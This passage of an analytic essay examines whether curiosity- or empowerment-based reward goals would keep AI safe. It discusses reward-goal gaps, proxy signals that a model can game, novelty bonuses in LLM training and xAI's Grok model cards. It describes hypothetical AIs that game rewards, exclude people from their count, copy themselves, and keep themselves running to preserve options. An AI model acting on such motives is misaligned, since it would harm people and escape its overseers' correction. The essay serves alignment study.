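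*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* notes that an AI that followed people's preferences would care about future generations if people now alive did. An AI that maximized people's empowerment would lack this reason, because a grandmother's hopes for her descendants don't affect how many outcomes she can bring about. If the objective doesn't count her descendants' power, the AI protects them only when doing so adds to the power of someone who is counted.

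### Uploads and the biological population

Jacob Cannell accepts that an empowering AI might change what humanity consists of. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he expects it to support uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of a person's mind. An upload wouldn't age and could think faster and use many bodies, so it would have far more empowerment than a biological person.

Cannell also finds it plausible that the AI would want "to upload and reduce the human biological population", which he sees as continuing a trend that richer and more educated societies have already begun. If its goal were to empower only a narrow group of people, it might try to end reproduction altogether, because children use resources that could have gone to the group and add nothing to the score. Cannell thinks this incentive weakens as the group grows to include humanity in general. By P's arithmetic,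 though, the incentive can remain however wide the group is, since every new person adds a term.

He doesn't suggest that the AI would kill anyone, and people who chose to be uploaded might regard the change as progress. Whether it would preserve humans, in each of the four senses, depends on what "humans" means. If uploads are human, some humans survive; otherwise humanity is extinct, however contented the uploads are. The people now alive survive only if an upload is the same person as the original. That is especially hard to believe when the scan leaves the brain intact, because the original still exists alongside the upload. A scan that destroys the brain avoids this problem, but the original may simply have died. Uploads might have enormous control over their lives, but whoever owned the computers could pause, copy or edit the uploads.

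An AI could act on a guess about whether an upload is the same person as the original. Suppose a person would have 20 bits of empowerment a year for another 50 years, or 25 bits a year indefinitely as an upload. At an annual discount factor of 0.99, staying biological is worth about 790 bits and uploading 2,500. If the scan is fatal, the AI would favour uploading if it put the chance that the upload was the same person above 32%. Many people would refuse at those odds, and some would say that no experiment could establish the odds.

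Cannell answers that an AI can't empower people over time without keeping track of who they are. If people ended up horribly altered, he argues, the fault would lie in how the AI recognised their future selves, which any design has to get right. But this only moves the problem to the recognition step, because the empowerment formula scores whichever future agent the AI picks out, without testing whether that agent is still the same person.

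The choice of formula matters even more if people can be copied. Cannell looks forward to minds that split and merge. If an upload with 3 bits makes 999 copies of itself, the total rises from 3 bits to 3,000, so an AI that added up bits would encourage copying. But P falls from 3 to −6.97, so an AI that maximised P would forbid copying or refuse to count the copies as people.

### Recognising a person

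Cannell expects an AI to recognise agents fairly easily. He cites a definition of an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. For example, a person whose light switches were rewired would soon press different ones. Cannell suggests a related definition of an agent as a system that keeps its power to affect the future.

Neither definition picks out humans. Someone in a coma wouldn't respond to rewired switches and has almost no power over the future, so an AI that recognised people by their agency might leave out those who most need protection. Companies, however, easily qualify as agents. Cannell counts both organisations and the two halves of a brain as agents. An AI that counted a firm as well as its hundred employees would have 101 agents to empower, and might strengthen the firm in ways that weaken its employees.

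He thinks an empowering AI might well include animals, aliens or even dead people, depending on how broadly it recognised agency, and that a broad definition would be more robust. Steven Byrnes, replying to him, doubts that the idea of empowerment stretches that far. Byrnes has no idea how someone could spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible.

Including animals could change the AI's priorities completely. Suppose a hen has 1 bit of power and a person has 20. Under P with ξ = 1, giving the hen a second bit does as much good as giving unlimited power to about 262,000 such people. The rule that protects the weakest person in a human population would then give people almost no weight compared with the world's poultry. An AI that added up bits would value a bit equally for a hen or a person, and would probably help whichever took fewer resources to empower.

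If AIs counted, an AI that added up bits could raise the total by copying itself or increasing its own power, and its goal would drift from human empowerment towards self-empowerment. The other formula, P, would remove that incentive by giving a very powerful AI almost no weight. However, a billion weak AI systems with 1 bit each would count for far more than eight billion people with 20 bits each, so anyone able to create such systems could divert the robot's help from people.

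An agent can be just as tempted to leave others out of the count. Byrnes writes that somebody who learns that another person is helpless may help, avoid thinking about it, or stop regarding that person as someone who matters. All three relieve the discomfort, and he doesn't see how training could reliably produce only the first. P has the same flaw. Excluding the person with 0 bits raises the score from −0.17 to 3, just as their death would, and the agent doesn't have to change anything in the world to do it.

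Heitzig and Potham warn of a similar failure, in which faults in training give the robot a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world, leading to wishful thinking. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, they say that every other approach to alignment also faces the question of who counts as human. That is true, but an assistant that carries out one person's orders can work for years without a definition of humanity, whereas a robot that maximises P needs one before it can compare any two actions. Designers could set the definition in advance and keep the robot from revising it, at the risk of locking in a mistake. If they let the robot learn the definition, they would have to make sure that it never gained anything by excluding people from it.

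## Can training give an agent either motive?

A perfect formula for curiosity or human empowerment would protect people only if an AI came to pursue what the formula describes. Designers can use the formula as a training reward, but training acts on an AI's behaviour and affects its goals only indirectly, so two AIs could earn identical rewards and still have different goals.

### The reward and the goal

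AIXI and the knowledge-seeking agents don't have this gap. They choose actions by calculating their reward formula, so the formula is their goal by definition. When a neural network is trained by reinforcement learning, the training program instead uses the reward after each attempt to adjust the network's internal settings, which makes whatever the network just did more or less likely. After training ends, the network keeps acting on those settings even if the program stops computing the reward.

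Suppose designers reward a robot for entering rooms it hasn't seen, and in every training building the unseen rooms happen to have blue doors. The robot might come to seek unfamiliar rooms, or it might come to seek blue doors. If π₁ and π₂ are the two policies and R is the total reward in training, then

R(π₁) = R(π₂)

and nothing in the reward favours the first policy over the second. The difference appears only in a building where the blue doors lead to familiar rooms. More varied training buildings would rule out blue doors, but they can't rule out a goal that leads to the same behaviour in every building the designers include.

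For the same reason, we can't infer language models' motives from the low curiosity scores that Huang and colleagues found, which measure how the models behaved in tests.

### Motives that pass for curiosity

Alexander raises this problem for Musk's plan in Astral Codex Ten. He imagines that Musk rewards an AI for every action that seems curious and punishes every action that doesn't. The AI uncovers hidden Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. Alexander describes three motives that could produce this record:

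| What the AI has come to want | Why it looks curious in training | What it might do with enough power |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about every atom in the solar system, especially the ones people find interesting | It has to explore to find out | Empty the solar system, so that there is nothing left to be unsure of |
| Knowledge of things that already exist | Everything it can study already exists | Forbid people to have children, who would only complicate matters |
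| Complexity, as information theory measures it | People are more complex than moon rocks | Replace people with random noise |

The first motive is the hardest to detect. Suppose the solar system contains 1,000 facts and the AI knows 600 of them. Learning 100 more would raise the share it knows to 70%, but destroying the things the other 400 facts are about would raise it to 100%. A weak AI with this motive can only explore, so it behaves just like a curious one, and more tests wouldn't expose it until it was strong enough to destroy those things.

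An agent with the second motive would leave the people now alive in place, but humanity would end with them. An agent with either of the other two would probably kill everyone. Alexander doesn't estimate how likely any of these motives is, and training might well produce something closer to ordinary curiosity. He argues that Musk couldn't tell from a perfect record in training which motive the agent had.

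### Investigating without curiosity

Training might also produce an excellent investigator with no curiosity. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could learn about the world and test hypotheses without valuing curiosity, just as chess programs win without the dedication that human players need.

Such an AI would investigate whatever could change its plans. Suppose it has to build a power station on one of two sites and knows that one floods, but not which. A station is worth 100 units on the dry site and nothing on the other. If the AI guesses, it can expect 50 units. A survey that identifies the dry site raises this to 100, so it is worth up to 50 units. Once the AI knows the answer, a second survey is worth nothing. Studying the songs of a nearby village is also worth nothing if no song could affect where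 to build.

Learning is not this AI's lasting goal, so the first premise of the case for a curious AI does not hold for it. It would study people only as long as knowing about them was useful.

Cannell also treats curiosity as a means of gaining control, because an agent that predicts the world better can control it better. He writes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that intelligent agents "first seek to be surprised, then to control, and finally to exploit". If he is right, an AI could become less curious as it matures, even if training encouraged curiosity.

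Human curiosity, however, is some evidence that training could make an agent value exploration for its own sake. Byrnes points out that people and animals do things out of curiosity long before they have any reason to think it will bring them power. Evolution favoured animals that left more descendants, and some of them came to explore for the sake of exploring. Training that rewarded discoveries across a huge range of tasks might give an AI a similar drive. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI could have its own messy collection of urges, but they expect those urges to differ radically from ours. Human evolution gives some support to that view too, since it favoured leaving descendants but gave us drives for other things.

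### Would an AI form the right idea of empowerment?

Commenting on Cannell's essay, Byrnes doubts three claims that the proposal needs: that an AI would form a robust concept of empowerment, that some known training method would make the AI want empowerment for humanity, and that the result would be good for people. His worries about hoarded savings and brainwashing concern the third claim.

Byrnes's first doubt is that an AI would learn the word "empowerment" from everyday examples, such as videos of people helping one another, and he expects the resulting concept to be a bundle of associations. That might be enough to recognise a wheelchair ramp as empowering, but it gives no clear answer for his pet turtle or for the strange futures that a superintelligence could create. He would prefer researchers to work out a formula now, invent a new word for it, and teach the AI both, with many worked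 examples.

Cannell replies that he meant the designers to build in the part of the AI that estimates people's empowerment, rather than have the AI learn its goal as a concept. Evolution similarly built into bacteria a tendency to swim towards sugar, so they act as if they were maximising their empowerment, although they have no concept of it. Cannell also expects any powerful AI to need a robust way of estimating empowerment for its own planning.

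This would remove the gap between reward and goal, since the AI would plan with the formula directly. But the estimator has to identify people, and what they can do, inside a world model that the AI has learned and nobody has labelled. Cannell accepts that this is a fundamental problem. A rough estimate is also risky, as the bacteria show, because they would follow sugar into a trap as readily as towards a better place to live. His design also differs from a typical language model, which has no separate planner to attach an estimator to.

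### Would any training signal make an AI want it?

Byrnes's second doubt is that teaching an AI the formula wouldn't make it care about the result, any more than learning the definition of utilitarianism makes a student a utilitarian. He says he will remain very concerned until somebody shows him the exact signal designers would use. He is working on the problem himself, and doesn't expect any solution he can think of to produce a pure desire for human empowerment.

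Cannell suggests *correlation-guided proxy matching*, which he calls his "current best vague guess" about how the brain solves this problem. A baby might be born with a crude detector that responds to three dark blobs arranged roughly like a face. Later the baby learns a far better concept of a face, which is active at mostly the same times as the crude detector. This overlap lets the inborn drives connect to the better concept. To do the same in an AI, designers would need some crude, measurable sign of human empowerment to connect the AI's motivation to its own, better concept of human empowerment.

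Several concepts can overlap with the same sign. Suppose the sign is people's own reports of how much choice they have, and these reports are accurate in 99% of training cases. Training will then favour the wrong goal. An AI that wants people to have choices will do well, but one that wants people to *say* they have choices will do slightly better, because the reward follows the reports even in the 1% of cases where they are wrong.

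Byrnes's example of a person troubled by someone else's helplessness has the same structure, because a signal that measured only the person's discomfort would reward looking away as much as helping.

Cannell answers that anyone trying to build an AI that wanted power for itself would face the same problem. That may be true if designers have to install the goal deliberately, but an AI could also come to want power without anyone intending it. Staying switched on and keeping options open help with almost any long task, so rewarding an AI for finishing tasks also reinforces those habits. Training reinforces a concern for other people's power only if designers find a way to reward it.

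People also couldn't easily check which motive they had produced, since an altruistic AI and a selfish one would behave much alike at first. Cannell proposes testing AIs in sealed simulated worlds and using interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a network. The simulated worlds would expose a bad motive only if the AI had both the power and the incentive to act on it there. Interpretability tools could avoid this limitation if people could recognise a goal inside the network.

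### What curiosity bonuses do for language models

Researchers do add curiosity rewards when training language models, but they do it to widen the search for solutions. A model learning to solve mathematics problems often settles early on one way of reasoning and stops trying others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, counter this by rewarding the model for answers that it finds surprising. Their bonus is

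B = −(1/T) [ log π(o₁) + log π(o₂) + … + log π(o_T) ]

where o₁ to o_T are the tokens of the answer and π is the probability that the model gave each token, given everything before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 90%, B is 0.11. At 50%, it is 0.69. The total reward is then

r̃ = r + ω · min( |r|/κ, αB )

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of r, and ω sets its weight, which the designers usually reduce as training goes on. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ at 4 and the other two settings at 1:

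| Answer | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Right and surprising | 1.25 |
| Right and familiar | 1.11 |
| Wrong and surprising | −0.75 |
| Wrong and familiar | −0.89 |

Because of the cap, no wrong answer can beat a right one, however original it is. Confident mistakes do worst.

Dai and colleagues tried this on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with four sets of mathematics problems. The average score was 48.2% with ordinary training and 50.6% with the bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly. When they kept it at full strength throughout, the average was 48.2%, the same as with ordinary training.

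*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) restricts the reward for novelty even more tightly. Only correct answers earn its bonus, which depends on how much an answer differs from the most similar earlier one. On six mathematics benchmarks, the bonus raised a small model's average success rate by 4.0 percentage points with one attempt and by 4.2 with sixteen. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes a bonus based on Schmidhuber's ideas about compression, with a weight of only 0.1.

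These restrictions make sense because some novelty measures let a model raise its score by writing incoherent text, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes. This is the text version of the noisy television. In mathematics, an answer key prevents it. Most questions about people and societies have no answer key, and *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) leaves open how to reward exploration without the model learning to game the reward when answers can't be verified automatically.

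These bonuses all differ from the curiosity Musk has in mind. Dai and colleagues' bonus rewards a model for surprise at its own answer, which needn't involve learning anything about the world, and it works best when the designers remove it before training ends. It might still make the model a little more inquisitive in general, but Dai and colleagues didn't test for that. They measured accuracy, confidence and variety in mathematics.

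### What xAI says about training Grok

Musk's company xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, is presumably the one most likely to have trained a model for curiosity, but its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) doesn't list curiosity among the training objectives. According to the card, the company trained Grok 4.6 first on a large body of data, then on selected examples, and then by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". The tasks listed for training Grok as an agent are office work, programming, web development, computer-aided design and speeding up code for AI chips.

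The accounts of earlier models don't mention it either. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the final stages of training in almost the same words. The safety training described in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) teaches the model to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) sorts the behaviours xAI tests for safety into potential for abuse, concerning tendencies and potentially harmful capabilities. Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) noted at the time that Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with no such document. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* could give only a broad outline of Grok 4's training, which was text prediction followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning.

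The public evidence here doesn't show that xAI has ever made curiosity a training objective, but it doesn't rule it out. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data, and the phrase "human and synthetic reward signals" is vague enough to include a reward for answers that sound curious.

The Grok 4.6 card does mention truth-seeking, the other half of Musk's original phrase. Truth-seeking is part of the company's mission, and the model's system prompts, the standing instructions it receives before a user's message, steer it towards that goal. In the card's tests of honesty and accuracy, error rates were low, but Grok 4.6 did worse than the less capable Grok 4.5. It made unsupported claims at a rate of 1.7%, compared with 0.98% for Grok 4.5, and its dishonesty rate under pressure to lie was 1.90%, compared with 0.67%.

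In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX employees that they would be Grok's "parents" and that it would learn from their work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). The aim was to make the AI "human-aligned", which sounds more like learning human values than curiosity.

A model's behavior can also differ greatly from its stated aim. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Grok had been instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Musk said he had tried changing the system prompt without success, and that the problem was in the underlying model. The episode is little evidence of what training for curiosity would do, since there is no sign in xAI's records that anyone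 had tried it.

### Are obedience and human values any easier?

Alexander says that the gap between reward and goal is no worse for xAI than for anybody else. An AI that follows orders in training could also have picked up some other motive that happened to produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that companies can no more make an AI care about laws and guardrails than make it want a wonderful future for everyone. They compare today's friendly AIs to our ancestors, whose appetites led them to healthy meals on the savannah but lead their descendants to Oreos.

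Alexander nevertheless thinks that curiosity would be harder in practice. Companies can sell obedient AI now, so they can work out some of the problems on each generation before anyone builds a superintelligence. A maximally curious AI would be less useful for office work, so its makers would get less practice. Many researchers also hope that AIs slightly more intelligent than people will help solve the problem of controlling later ones. An obedient AI would do that work if asked, while a curious one might prefer to study insects. More speculatively, he suspects that narrowly missing the right kind of curiosity would be unusually bad, because the motives closest to it include an interest in vivisection.

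The argument about practice is the strongest of these. SpaceXAI can report that Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 1.10% for Grok 4.5, and can try to lower the figure again. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model has a lasting wish to learn. But this practice is worth much less if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good behaviour in a weak AI is a poor guide to what a superintelligence will do.

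Musk worried that morality would be harder to train because of the "Waluigi effect", in which teaching an AI to be good also makes it easy to flip the AI into the opposite. Alexander sees little evidence for this. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and when he tested it in 2023, it refused to praise Hitler even after praising a series of other historical figures. He adds that curiosity would be no safer if the effect were real, because a curious AI could flip into one that preferred boring things and sterilised the Earth to replace its cities with moon dust.

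Cannell's optimistic answer for empowerment is that a short formula is safer than a model of changing human values. Although the formula makes the goal easier to write down, it doesn't make it easier to train an agent to pursue that goal, and a small error in training could be disastrous. Cannell's altruistic and selfish AIs differ only in whose power they try to increase, so an agent that learned everything correctly except whose power to increase would be the selfish AI he hopes to avoid.
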